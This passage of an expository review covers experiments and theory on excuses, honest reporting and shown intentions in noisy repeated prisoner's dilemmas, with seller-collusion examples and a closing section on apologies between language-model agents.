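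If messages helped players coordinate, they did so indirectly. Players saw their partner's first message only after both had moved, so nobody could use it to propose cooperation in the first round. The higher cooperation rate in that round must come from what participants expected to happen later, or from what they had learned with earlier partners.

An aversion to lying explains why the messages carried any information. Deliberate defectors told the truth about 60% of the time, although lying earned more. In the low treatment, constant liars earned 0.39 points a round, more than any other group, while open defectors, who always defected and admitted it, earned 0.26. In the high treatment, constant liars earned 0.99, about as much as cooperators, and open defectors earned 0.80. Yet open defectors outnumbered constant liars by two to one in the low treatment and by almost four to one in the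 high one. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people may find lying psychologically unpleasant, or that the open defectors never discovered that it earned more. But since defectors were equally honest in both treatments, an aversion to lying can't by itself explain why messages helped in only one of them.

A player willing to lie may gain by lying only some of the time. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) models a patient sender who reports to one receiver after another, none of whom knows how much the sender dislikes lying. If receivers think this dislike might be almost as large as the gain from a lie, in the best equilibrium every type of sender earns nearly as much as if they could commit in advance to a rule for when to tell the truth. In the high treatment, such a rule might be to use the excuse for at most 11% of deliberate defections, so that the excuse is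 more likely to be true than false. Each receiver in the model appears only once, so it fits a seller with many customers better than it fits Ada and Ben.

Arechar and colleagues suggest that first-round cooperation fell in the low treatment because talk made players suspicious of one another. *When words fail* (Spencer and Russell, 2025), a prisoner's dilemma experiment, also found more cooperation without communication about intentions. But if the suspicion Arechar and colleagues describe came from meeting liars, first-round cooperation should have declined over the session as participants met more of them, and it showed no significant trend. For their explanation to hold, participants would have had to be wary from the start.

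The excuse may also have made defection more attractive. In simulations against the estimated mix of strategies in the low treatment, a constant liar earned 0.49 points a round, while a constant defector in the version without messages earned 0.39. Participants undecided between cooperating and defecting might have noticed that they could now defect and blame the computer. Arechar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Andersson and Wengström (2007) on repeated price competition without noise, in which free communication could harm cooperation and costly communication improved it, possibly because a fee made the messages harder to abuse.

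The design can't fully separate these explanations. Raising the ratio from 1.5 to 2 made cooperation an equilibrium, but it also made people more cooperative in general, and either change would make an excuse more believable. The payoffs in the low treatment did not rule out cooperation, since cooperation rose at such ratios when Rand and colleagues revealed players' true intentions. Players in the low treatment lacked a reason to believe what others said about their intentions.

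### The limits of two messages

Arechar and colleagues limited the messages people could send because free conversation would have made it harder to see exactly when people lied and which strategies they used. They regard the experiment as a conservative test, because earlier work found that people's own words often have larger effects than impersonal messages. Cooper and Kühn, who studied communication in a different cooperation game, concluded that a limited set of messages is not a good substitute for chat.

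With only two messages to choose from, participants couldn't express regret, name a cause, promise anything or stay silent. Someone who had defected on purpose and disliked lying had to confess, whereas in ordinary life they could have said nothing. Arechar and colleagues describe an experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg in which players of low ability could claim to be highly able. Of 28 such players, 6 made the false claim and 7 stayed silent. If some of the liars at Nottingham had been able to stay silent and had done so, the excuse would have been better evidence that a player meant to cooperate.

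Timing matters too. Ada normally knows she has slipped before she says anything, so she can save her excuse for when she needs it. In the experiment, "I chose C" accompanied every cooperative move, so it took no effort and drew no attention to the accident. People may take more notice of someone who brings up a mistake unprompted.

Free conversation seems most useful for making promises. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI chatbot, GPT-5.2. A single chat before the game raised the participants' cooperation from 49% to 84%. They kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. Chatting again before every round added less than one percentage point, but this game had no errors, so nobody had an accident to explain. When Dvorak and Fehrler let people chat in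 a noisy game, the participants became more lenient and more forgiving, and cooperation stayed high only if they could talk before every round.

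## Exchanging reports when each side sees something different

In the Nottingham experiment, both players saw the same moves, so they had no reason to tell each other what they had seen. Under private monitoring, each player sees a different noisy signal of what the other did, so Ada does not know what Ben saw. If she cooperated but her move looked like a defection to him, she does not know that there is anything to explain.

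### Two sellers and a secret price cut

Suppose Ada and Ben sell competing products and have agreed to keep their prices high. They are cooperating with each other, though at their customers' expense. Either seller can secretly offer discounts, and each sees only their own sales. If Ben's sales are low one month, Ada may have undercut him or demand may have been weak. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, point out that sellers in this position can form different beliefs, because one with low sales may suspect a price cut while the other suspects nothing.

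The payoffs, error rate and continuation probability from Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment show why this is a problem. If both sellers keep their prices high, each earns 27 a month on average, and if both cut, each earns 19. If only one cuts, that seller earns 35 and the other earns 3. Each seller's sales give the wrong impression of the other's price one month in ten, and the two sellers' errors are independent. After each month, there is a 0.8 chance of another month.

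Now suppose that both follow the grim rule, keeping their prices high until they have a month of low sales and then cutting for good. Ben has low sales in the first month. Under the rule, Ada began with a high price, so he concludes that he was unlucky. There is a 90% chance that her own sales were good, in which case she will keep her price high next month. Compared with what he would earn if both had cut their prices for good, Ben can expect to earn 15.7 more in total if he starts a price war and 18.7 more if he overlooks the bad month and goes back to following the rule, so he prefers to overlook it.

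Ada can work this out too. If Ben will overlook a bad first month, she can cut her price in that month without being punished, and the agreement breaks down. If both had seen Ben's sales figures, each would have expected the other to start cutting prices, and cutting would have been the best response. Ben's threat fails because he can't be confident that Ada knows the punishment is due.

Players can cooperate without communicating, but the known ways of doing so require them to randomise in a carefully balanced way. Dvorak and Fehrler quote Compte and Postlewaite, who call these equilibria "unrealistically complex and fragile". Sugaya (2011) proved a folk theorem without communication. It shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves alone, as long as each player can receive enough different signals.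 The advantage of communication is that it allows much simpler strategies.

### How reports replace a shared record

Matsushima and Kandori, and Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, let players announce what they have seen. For the two sellers, a month then has four steps:

1. Each seller sets a price.
2. Each sees their own sales.
3. Both announce whether their sales were low.
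4. Both use the announcements, and not their private sales figures, to decide what to do next.

Both sellers hear the same announcements, so both know when a punishment starts and ends. But they also need a reason to report honestly. If Ben's report of low sales led to a price war, he would keep quiet to avoid losing money. If it led Ada to compensate him, he would report low sales every month. The solution is to let his report change Ada's future earnings but not his own.

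Dvorak and Fehrler work out such an arrangement for the payoffs above. Each month, a random draw selects one of the two reports, and the sellers ignore the other. If the selected report is one of good sales, prices stay high. If Ben's report is selected and he had low sales, both sellers cut their prices for a month. In the next month, Ada keeps her price high while Ben undercuts her. They then return to high prices, or repeat the punishment if Ben reports low sales again.

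During the punishment, Ben earns 19 in one month and 35 in the next, which is almost exactly what he would have earned anyway. A 5% chance of a second month of price war removes the small difference. Ada loses about 27. If she secretly cuts her price, she gains 8 at once but raises her chance of punishment from 5% to 45%, which costs her 8.7 on average, just enough to outweigh the gain.

The random draw is needed so that Ben cannot protect himself by accusing Ada. If two reports of low sales cancelled each other out, a seller who had cheated could escape punishment by claiming to be a victim.

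This arrangement has two weaknesses. Honest sellers still punish each other for bad luck, so each earns 25.9 a month instead of 27. Ben also does equally well whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no positive reason to be honest. Dvorak and Fehrler note that players can have such a reason if their signals are correlated, as Matsushima and Kandori showed.

### Delayed reports and a third player

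Compte found that players can deter cheating with smaller losses by delaying their reports. In a simplified example, suppose Ada faces a penalty after every month in which Ben has low sales. Cheating gains her 8 and raises the chance of low sales by 80 percentage points, so the penalty must be at least 10 to deter her. Ben has low sales one month in ten even when Ada is honest, so a penalty of 10 reduces her payoff by an average of 1 a month.

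Now suppose that Ben reports only every second month, and Ada pays only if his sales were low in both months. The chance of this is 1% if she is honest and 9% if she cheats once, so the penalty must rise to 100. An honest Ada now pays an average of 1 every two months instead of every month. Cheating in both months is even less attractive, since it raises the chance of punishment to 81%.

The private information that caused the original problem is useful here, and Ben has to keep the first month's result to himself. If Ada learned that his sales had been good, she would know that she could no longer be punished in that period and could safely cut her price in the second month.

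Longer delays reduce the average loss further, but each extra month multiplies the necessary penalty by ten, and Ada can't lose more than the relationship is worth to her. With a continuation probability of 0.8, its future value is at most 32, which is too little for even a two-month delay. That delay would require a probability of at least about 0.93, which is why the theorems concern very patient players.

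The number of players also matters. With only two, any money Ada loses must either go to Ben, which tempts him to lie, or go to waste. If there is a third seller, Cal, Ada can pay him when Ben reports low sales, so Ben gains nothing from the report and the group loses no money. But Ben's sales also fall when Cal cuts his price, so Cal could earn money by cutting his price and getting Ada blamed. To prevent this, the sellers' reports have to reveal who cut the price.

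Compte proved a "Nash-threat" folk theorem for games with at least three players, covering outcomes that are better for everyone than permanent defection, and a separate result for two players. Matsushima and Kandori also proved folk theorems with voluntary reports, using reviews that cover many rounds for the two-player case. These theorems depend on assumptions about what the signals reveal. Sugaya's *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2012) proves a later version that requires "individual full rank", which roughly means that each move a player can make leaves a different statistical pattern in what others see.

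### When two reports reveal more than either alone

In the arrangements so far, Ben can infer something about Ada's price from his own sales. Awaya and Krishna (2016) showed that free, uncheckable messages can support collusion even when each seller's own sales are nearly useless as evidence. They assumed that the sellers' sales rise and fall together when their prices match and diverge when one seller secretly cuts its price. Neither seller can see the divergence from its own sales, but they can discover it by comparing figures.

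*Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) describes a game in which each player occasionally receives a signal. Signals arrive equally often whatever the players do, so neither player can learn anything about the other's conduct from their own signals alone. But the players' signals disagree ten times as often when somebody defects. Without communication, the only equilibrium is permanent defection. Players who communicate and can react quickly can achieve at least 89% of the payoff from full cooperation.

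The players punish disagreement between their reports, which also gives them a reason to be honest. If Ben receives a signal, Ada probably received one too, so the truth is his best guess at what she will report. A lie would make a mismatch more likely, and the punishment would hurt them both. The example doesn't contradict Sugaya's theorem that communication is unnecessary, because the theorem is about sufficiently patient players, while the players' patience here is fixed.

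Real cartels seem to use reports in this way. Dvorak and Fehrler cite a history of a sugar-refining cartel whose members met weekly, partly to find out whether anyone had cheated. They also cite Harrington and Skrzypacz, who studied various cartels and concluded that truthful sales reports were important in all of them.

Bao and colleagues tested whether people can use disagreement between their signals. They showed both signals to both players, as if everyone had reported honestly, so the experiment did not test whether players would do so. Each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one treatment the signals were independent, and in the other they were identical whenever both players had made the same move. In the second treatment, a mismatch therefore proved that only one player had defected, and the player who had cooperated knew it was the other.

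Cooperation was no higher with correlated signals than with independent ones, even though more than half of the participants with correlated signals used strategies that responded to mismatches. In theory, this should have made cooperation much easier. A grim player who punishes only mismatches needs a continuation probability of 0.54, compared with 0.81 when signals are independent, and the actual probability was 0.8. But most participants who responded to mismatches never forgave one, whereas those with independent signals could not be sure that their partner had defected and were often lenient.

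### Warning others in a larger community

Communication can also inform people who saw nothing. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) studied a population whose members meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Players see their partner's move correctly and remember who made it, but they rarely meet the same partner twice. Each player has a small chance of being a "bad type" who always defects.

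Punishing everybody after a defection doesn't work here, since bad types would soon set off a general collapse. Players have to punish individual cheaters, including those who cheated somebody else. Without messages, players can share information only through their moves, and each choice to cooperate or defect conveys a single yes or no. In a community of 1,000, it would take on the order of 1,000 rounds to share everybody's record. If partners can talk, each can pass on a whole blacklist. A list that reaches twice as many people each round reaches 1,000 people in about ten rounds.

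The theorems show that without communication, cooperation disappears if the size of the community, N, is much larger than the expected length of the game. With communication, cooperation is possible as long as the logarithm of N is much smaller than the expected length. The messages have to be detailed enough to cover the reputations of a substantial share of the population.

Simple blacklists are only approximately an equilibrium, because they break down in the unlikely case that a large share of the population are bad types. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore constructed a more complicated version in which players cooperate only after learning that enough others are willing to. Both versions assume that no one defects by accident. If each meeting carried a 5% chance of an accident and one defection put a player on the list for good, only about 8% of honest players would have stayed off the list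 after 50 meetings. A community whose members make mistakes would need some way for people to get off the list.

### Talking once or talking every round

Dvorak and Fehrler tested communication between partners at the University of Konstanz. Their 458 participants each played seven games, with a new partner each time. The games had the same payoffs, error rate and continuation probability as the sellers example. The nine treatments combined three kinds of information with three kinds of communication.

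Under perfect monitoring, players saw their partner's actual move as well as the noisy signals. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals but not each other's moves. Under private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about the other. Some participants could not communicate, some could chat freely for two minutes before the first round, and some could also chat for 40 seconds before each later round.

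The table, based on the 2018 version of the paper, gives changes in cooperation in percentage points across all seven games.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from one chat, compared with none | +53 | +39 | +44 |
| Change from round 1 to round 11 with one chat | −10 | −31 | −35 |
| Change from round 1 to round 11 with a chat every round | 0 | −8 | less than −1 |

One chat was enough to start cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring. When players could see each other's moves, it was also nearly enough to sustain cooperation. When they could not, the share of cooperative choices fell by about 33 percentage points over 11 rounds unless they could keep talking. Dvorak and Fehrler drew the same conclusion in the 2024 published version.

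Over all seven games, chatting every round raised average cooperation under perfect monitoring too, and the extra benefit was not significantly larger under public or private monitoring. By the last game, however, a single chat did as well as repeated chats under perfect monitoring, but not under public or private monitoring. The result under perfect monitoring is consistent with Anwar and Georgalos' finding that one chat was enough with an AI partner whose moves people could see. They add that the AI rarely defected first, so there was little for later conversations to repair.

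The results for public monitoring are harder to reconcile with the theory. Players there had no private observations to report, yet repeated chats helped them about as much as they helped players under private monitoring. The benefit must have come from something other than exchanging evidence. Almost every pair agreed at the start to cooperate, but few discussed what to do about a bad signal. Repeated chats let them decide how to respond when one appeared.

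In another experiment, *Communication in Repeated Games Under Private Monitoring*, players could tell each other after every round what they had privately seen. Most messages were truthful. Communication increased cooperation when the return to cooperating was low and had no significant effect when it was high. Arechar and colleagues found the opposite for claims about intentions. One possible reason is that players could learn from these reports even if they doubted each other's motives.

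### What people wrote after a bad signal

Dvorak and Fehrler had two assistants sort the chat messages into categories, and a message could fall into more than one. The next table shows what participants under private monitoring wrote when their pair had cooperated without a bad signal until the latest round.

| Content | After a first bad signal | After another good signal |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a bad signal | 64% | about 0% |
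| Expressed disappointment | 19% | 0% |
| Proposed that both cooperate | 17% | 14% |
| Accused the partner of cheating | 14% | 0% |
| Expressed trust | 8% | under 1% |
| Blamed chance | 4% | under 1% |
| Chatted about something else | 15% | 38% |

Many participants reported the signal just by saying that they had earned nothing, which could happen only to a player who had cooperated and received a bad signal. No one threatened punishment, and apologies appeared in only about one in a thousand of all participants' turns to chat under public or private monitoring. People mostly told their partner what they had seen and how they felt about it.

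Participants became more lenient as they had more chances to talk. These estimates, from the last three games, show how often they cooperated next.

| Previous round | No chat | One chat | Chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: cooperated, saw a bad signal | 43% | 68% | 79% |
| Private: cooperated, saw a bad signal | 43% | 59% | 73% |
| Public: defected, saw a bad signal | 8% | 14% | 34% |
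| Private: defected, saw a bad signal | 4% | 7% | 37% |

Chatting every round increased cooperation by the largest proportion after a player had defected and also seen a bad signal. Few pairs in that situation resumed cooperating without talking again.

The evidence on which messages helped is less clear. The statistical model in the 2024 appendix implies that, under private monitoring, pairs cooperated about 32% of the time in the round after a bad signal if neither player reported anything relevant. The figure was 66% if the player who had seen the signal mentioned it, and 84% if the only report came from the other player, who said that they had cooperated. But people who planned to keep cooperating may also have been more willing to talk. In the 2018 analysis of all later rounds, small talk and off-topic chat were significantly associated with cooperation, but sharing information was not.

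The chats also show that most excuses were true when players did not have to give one. Among players whose move had come across as a defection, 30% of those who had actually cooperated said so. Under private monitoring, only 8% of those who had defected claimed to have cooperated, and under public monitoring only 3% did. Most of the others said nothing about their move. As a result, the claim was true 61% of the time under private monitoring and 83% under public monitoring. At Nottingham, where players could not stay silent, most such excuses were false.

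## Cooperation when intentions are shown instead of claimed

At Konstanz, most of the excuses people chose to give were true, but a partner couldn't be sure of any particular one. Rand and colleagues removed this doubt by having the computer tell both players, after each round of a noisy repeated game, which moves they had chosen and which had actually occurred. Since players couldn't lie about their intentions, the effect on cooperation shows how much difference perfect proof of an accident would make.

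The 338 participants played at a Harvard laboratory. As at Nottingham, the continuation probability was 7/8 and the error rate, in the versions with errors, was 1/8. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3 points in the low-return games and 8 in the high-return games. Some participants saw their partner's intentions, some saw only the actual moves, and some played without errors. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Rand and colleagues reused three of the six groups (both groups with hidden intentions and the high-return group without errors) from Fudenberg and colleagues' earlier experiment.

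### Why errors stop mattering

Suppose Ada and Ben both play the grim strategy, but react to intentions instead of moves. Each cooperates until one of them chooses to defect, and then both defect for good. If the computer turns Ada's cooperation into a defection, Ben loses points in that round but keeps cooperating. On average, this pair cooperates for all eight of the expected rounds, while a grim pair that can't see intentions cooperates for only about three, because it stops at the first accident.

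Accidents still change what each round pays. The table gives Ada's payoffs in the low-return game.

| Chosen moves | Without errors | Average with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 0.875 |
| Only Ada cooperates | −2 | −1.375 |
| Only Ada defects | 3 | 2.375 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.125 |

Each payoff with errors is three-quarters of the payoff without them, plus 0.125. Rescaling every payoff in the same way can't change which of two strategies earns more, so for players who react only to intentions, the game with errors has the same equilibria as the game without them. These players also lose nothing by ignoring outcomes. The computer reverses moves at random, so once Ben knows what Ada chose, he can learn nothing more about her from the outcome.

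The low-return payoffs match those of Nottingham's low treatment, so cooperation between these players again requires a continuation probability of at least 0.67, compared with 0.25 at the high return. Both thresholds are below the actual probability of 7/8. With hidden intentions, cooperation was still an equilibrium at the high return, but at the low return the only equilibrium was for both players to defect in every round.

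### The risk of cooperating at the low return

Even where cooperation is an equilibrium, a cooperative player may meet someone who always defects. Earlier experiments suggested that people cooperate more when the grim strategy does better than constant defection against an even mix of the two. Rand and colleagues checked this for the low-return game with shown intentions.

In a game with an expected length of eight rounds, the first round has a weight of 1/8 in the average payoff and the later rounds have a combined weight of 7/8. A grim player who meets a constant defector averages −11/8 in the first round and 1/8 in each later round, when both defect. The grim player's overall average is therefore (1/8)(−11/8) + (7/8)(1/8) = −4/64. The defector averages 19/8 in the first round and 1/8 in each later round, for an overall average of 26/64.

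| Strategy | Against intention-based grim | Against constant defection | Against an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-based grim | 56/64 | −4/64 | 26/64 |
| Constant defection | 26/64 | 8/64 | 17/64 |

The grim player earns 26/64 of a point a round against the mix, and the defector earns 17/64. The grim player does better than the defector when at least 29% of the other players are grim. At the high return, 5% would be enough.

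### How much cooperation came back

The next table shows how often participants chose to cooperate in the last four games of each session, once they had some experience.

| | Shown intentions | No errors | Hidden intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, all rounds | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| Low return, first round | 75% | 73% | 54% |
| High return, all rounds | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| High return, first round | 86% | 83% | 76% |

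Showing intentions raised overall cooperation by 28 percentage points at the low return and 16 at the high one. Both increases are statistically significant, though the first-round increase at the high return is not. Cooperation was about as common as in the games without errors. At the low return it was 60%, compared with 49% without errors, but that difference could be chance. By contrast, unverified messages helped only at the higher of the two returns that Arechar and colleagues tested.

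Because of errors, a player who means to cooperate 60% of the time does so 57.5% of the time. Adjusting the cooperation rates above for errors gives average earnings at the low return of about 0.58 points a round with shown intentions and 0.37 with hidden ones. At the high return, they were about 4.1 and 3.4. Over eight rounds, showing intentions raised each player's earnings by about 1.7 points at the low return and 5.8 at the high one.

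Rand and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used and what each would earn against the rest. At the low return, constant defection earned the most when intentions were hidden, at 3.7 points a game. When intentions were shown, it earned 4.1, while grim and tit-for-tat players who reacted to intentions earned 5.5. Participants seem to have learned this as they played, since first-round cooperation rose over the session when they could see intentions but showed no significant trend when they could not.

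At this error rate, inferring intentions is a poor substitute for seeing them. Mahadew and Shock simulated pairs of agents that inferred each other's intentions, and cooperation between them collapsed at close to this rate. When the same kind of agent was paired with tit-for-tat, a fixed rule that mistaken beliefs could not disrupt, it kept its advantage over agents that took moves at face value. Players who can see that a defection was an accident have no reason to form mistaken beliefs about it.

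### What players did with the information

When a partner's intended move differed from the actual one, 82% of participants' next moves matched the intention. Someone who always defects would match every intended defection without paying attention to it, so Rand and colleagues repeated the count without people who rarely cooperated and got 85%. They estimated that 77% of participants at the low return and 69% at the high return used strategies that ignored outcomes.

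Participants also needed less memory when intentions were shown. Of the cooperative strategies, 74% at the low return and 81% at the high return looked back no further than the previous round, compared with 43% at both returns when intentions were hidden. Rand and colleagues infer that people had been using longer histories to work out what their partners intended.

Showing intentions also removes the benefit of the doubt from deliberate defectors, but this reduced forgiveness less than one might expect. At the high return, players forgave 66% of first defections when the partner's intentions were hidden and 55% when they could see that the partner had chosen to defect. At the low return, the figures were 29% and 28%. Much of the leniency in noisy games may therefore come from a wish to save the relationship rather than a belief that the defection was an accident.

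### Why some people punished a known accident

At the low return, participants cooperated 92% of the time after a partner had meant to cooperate and had done so. They cooperated 78% of the time after a partner had meant to cooperate but defected by accident, even though they knew it was an accident.

Rand and colleagues estimate that 15% of participants in this treatment used a "punitive" strategy, which means defecting for two rounds after two consecutive rounds in which the partner either chose to defect or defected by accident. Because this strategy does not punish a single accident, it can explain only part of the fall from 92% to 78%.

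At the high return, the exception was instead a "tolerant" form of tit-for-tat, used by an estimated 19% of participants. This strategy punishes only a defection that the partner both intended and carried out. If a partner tried to defect and the computer turned the move into cooperation, these players did not punish the attempt. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players wanted to show their willingness to cooperate because they had so much to gain from cooperation. The evidence for tolerance is weaker than the evidence for punishment. Participants cooperated 36% of the time after a failed attempt to defect and 28% after a successful one, a difference that could be due to chance.

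Rand and colleagues offer two explanations for why people punish accidents. One is that some people dislike earning less than their partner, whatever the cause. An accident in the low-return game leaves Ada with 3 points and Ben with −2. If he defects in the next round while she cooperates, their totals are equal again at 1 each. In the high-return game, the gap is twice as large, 10 points instead of 5, but a pair that falls into mutual defection loses six times as much per round. Revenge there therefore risks a larger loss relative to the gap it closes, which fits the lower rate of punishment.

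The other explanation is fear. Ben may believe that Ada meant well but worry that she expects him to retaliate and will defect first. Rand and colleagues argue that this matters more at the low return, where they consider cooperation only barely the safer choice, but their payoffs suggest a wider margin. If Ben has to choose between grim and constant defection from that point on, grim is better as long as he thinks there is at least a 29% chance that Ada will also play grim. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

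Experiments in which people meet only once provide some evidence for the first. In Gago's *Reciprocity and Uncertainty* (2020), one player chose how to split 100 points with a partner, who could then give up 1 point to take 3 away from the chooser. Some choosers picked an option that would probably give an equal split, but a die roll could change it to 80 points for the chooser and 20 for the partner. After that accident, partners took away an average of 3.29 points. When the same split resulted from the die alone, they took 3.32. The partners were correcting the inequality and took nothing extra for blame. If this also explains the punitive players, a proven accident still calls for compensation, because proof doesn't restore the points Ben lost.

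### Why outcomes matter more between strangers

The partners in Gago's experiment cared about intentions. They took away 4.68 points when a chooser tried to take 80 points but the die produced an equal split, compared with 0.1 when the die alone produced an equal split. In other one-shot experiments, outcomes played a much larger role.

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 by rolling one of three dice, weighted towards a selfish, fair or generous split. The choice of die showed the player's intention, but any die could produce any split. The other player could then add up to $9 to the first player's money or subtract up to $9 from it, at no cost. Of 30 responders, 11 reacted only to the outcome, 14 to both the outcome and the intention, and none to the intention alone. The other 5 always added $9.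 A selfish outcome lowered the average response by $4.29 compared with a fair one, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47.

Inequality explains about half of that outcome effect, since a selfish outcome lowered the response by $2.17 even when chance alone decided the split. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people also hold others responsible for bad results they had some control over, even unintended ones. Gago found no such extra blame, perhaps because his responders had to pay to punish.

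In *Reciprocity*, Dato and Friehe (2024) also charged participants for punishing and found that outcomes had more than twice the effect of intentions. The 549 participants tended to reward a partner whose unkind choice happened to turn out well, and to punish one whose kind choice turned out badly. Dislike of inequality fitted these choices better than social norms did. But in a wage experiment reported in *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes*, Charness and Levine (2007) found that workers reacted strongly to what the firm had meant to pay and more modestly to what they received.

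Unlike these responders, Ben will meet his partner again, and Ada's intention is his best guide to her next move. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, tested this difference with a two-dice version of the game. Of 31 responders who could only punish or reward, 14 considered intentions and 14 considered outcomes. Of another 31 who could either keep their partner for a second round or switch to a new one, 24 considered intentions and 8 considered outcomes.

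Martin and Cushman suggest that people punish accidents because punishment can teach someone to be more careful, even though a player who had already chosen the fair die had nothing to learn from it. In a pilot with two rounds, responders hardly ever punished a partner they would meet again, because they feared retaliation. Ben can't leave or impose a separate fine, so he can punish Ada only by ceasing to cooperate. That gives him another reason to overlook an accident.

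Showing intentions can still be valuable when there is no next round. Chan and Wolk (2023), in *Reciprocity with stochastic loss*, studied 234 pairs in which one player sent points to the other. There was a 50% chance that one point was lost before the rest tripled in value. The receiver then decided how much to send back. For the same amount received, receivers who could see whether a point had been lost returned about 20% more than those who could not. They returned more even when no point had been lost.

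### Proof that is costly, incomplete or optional

Rand and colleagues made proof of intentions free, infallible and automatic. Real-world evidence, including technical evidence, may have none of these properties, and the payoffs in their study show how much each one matters.

If players had to pay for proof, it could be worth buying even at quite a high price. Someone who means to cooperate in 60% of eight rounds averages 0.6 accidents a game. Proof was worth 1.7 points a game at the low return, so players would gain if it cost less than about 2.8 points per accident. At the high return, the limit is about 7.7 points. These limits assume that people would cooperate as much as they did when proof was free.

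Missing evidence does more harm. Suppose that a low-return grim pair forgives proven accidents but treats every other defection as deliberate.

| Accidents that players can prove | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| All | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.53 |
| None | 0.41 |

If two players using the grim strategy can't prove one accident in ten, they lose about a quarter of the benefit that proof adds, because a single unproven accident ends their cooperation for good. More forgiving strategies would lose less. Forgery is easier to tolerate, in theory. If players can prove every real accident, a grim pair can keep cooperating until about two-thirds of deliberate defections come with convincing false proof. Above that share, players do better by defecting.

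The automatic display also revealed intended defections that the computer had turned into cooperation. If Ada could choose what to show, she would prove that her accidental defections were unintended and keep quiet about these failed attempts to defect. This would weaken the deterrent only slightly, raising the continuation probability that grim players need at the low return from 0.67 to 0.70.

The source of the accidents may also have helped. In an online follow-up with 96 people, Rand and colleagues described the same odds either as an error that changed a player's choice or as a lottery that the player had chosen. These participants rated the bad result as less intentional when it came from an error (2.27 on a seven-point scale) than when it came from a lottery (3.33). Participants in the main experiment also had no control over how often the computer reversed their moves. Outside the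 laboratory, someone who expects to be forgiven for every proven accident has less reason to prevent accidents.

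## Apologies between language-model agents

In most of the experiments so far, people sent the signals, but agents built on large language models can also apologise, pay compensation and make promises when they negotiate or share work with one another. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues tested whether such agents cooperate after they apologise. They used Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) and Mistral Large 3 (Mistral).

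### From an imposed outcome to the next move

Each trial paired two copies of the same model in a prisoner's dilemma scored in penalty points, so lower scores were better. The instructions called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B". A trial had five steps:

1. The researchers told both agents how the last round had ended, although the agents had not actually played it.
2. Each agent decided, without knowing the other's decision, whether to send an apology of up to 30 words. It also picked a reason for its decision from a list: remorse, repairing trust, future strategic benefit, politeness, no responsibility, or other.
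3. In one experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points.
4. Each agent saw the other's decision, message, reason and any payment.
5. Both agents chose their next move, and the trial ended.

The researchers used three sets of penalties.

| Last round | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 each | 2 each | 5 each |
| Only one defected | 0 for the defector, 10 for the other | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
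| Both defected | 6 each | 8 each | 8 each |

In the mild version, a donation game, an agent that cooperates gives up 2 points to spare its partner a loss of 8. In the harsh version, two agents that take turns exploiting each other average 5 points a round, the same as two that always cooperate, so what looks like retaliation may just be the other agent taking its turn to exploit.

In 480 trials, the agents knew only how the last round had ended. In another 7,680, they also learned the outcome of the round before that and which agents had apologised then. The remaining 480 trials allowed payments but gave no earlier history. Each combination of conditions ran ten times per model.

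### Who apologised for what

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every round in which they had defected, and rarely after one in which they had cooperated. In the trials with an earlier round, GPT-5.5 was 95 percentage points more likely to apologise after exploiting the other agent than after being exploited. The difference was 97 points for Gemini and 14 for Claude. Mistral was 11 points less likely to apologise after exploiting the other agent than after being exploited.

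When there was no earlier round, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials in which it had exploited the other agent and all 30 in which the other agent had exploited it. The reported figures imply that Claude apologised in 17 of the 30 trials in which it had exploited the other agent and 6 of the 30 in which it had been exploited. Claude also apologised after some rounds of mutual cooperation, but only in the harsh version, where both agents received 5 penalty points despite cooperating. It may have been expressing regret for a bad result, as people do about things that were not their fault.

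Claude's apologies also depended on whether the other agent had apologised before. After exploiting the other agent, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had. After mutual defection, the figures were 98% and 42%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for their defections regardless of what had happened earlier.

### What the agents did next

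The next table covers trials in which one agent had exploited the other and then sent an apology, with no option to pay.

| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Victim cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini | 99% | 46% |
| Claude | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral | 48% | 21% |

Claude cooperated only 41% of the time when it did not apologise, so its apologies helped to predict its next move. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for nearly every defection, so a partner that knew it was facing one of these models could have learned almost nothing more about its next move from an apology.

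More than half of the victims of Gemini agents defected in the next round, although the apologiser almost always cooperated. A contrite tit-for-tat pair would make the same moves before returning to cooperation, so these defections do not necessarily show a failure to forgive. The trials ended too soon to show whether the pairs would have returned to cooperation.

After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often when it had apologised (49% of the time) than when it had not (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents almost always cooperated after apologising, and so did their partners. Claude cooperated 79% of the time when it had apologised and 51% when it had not.

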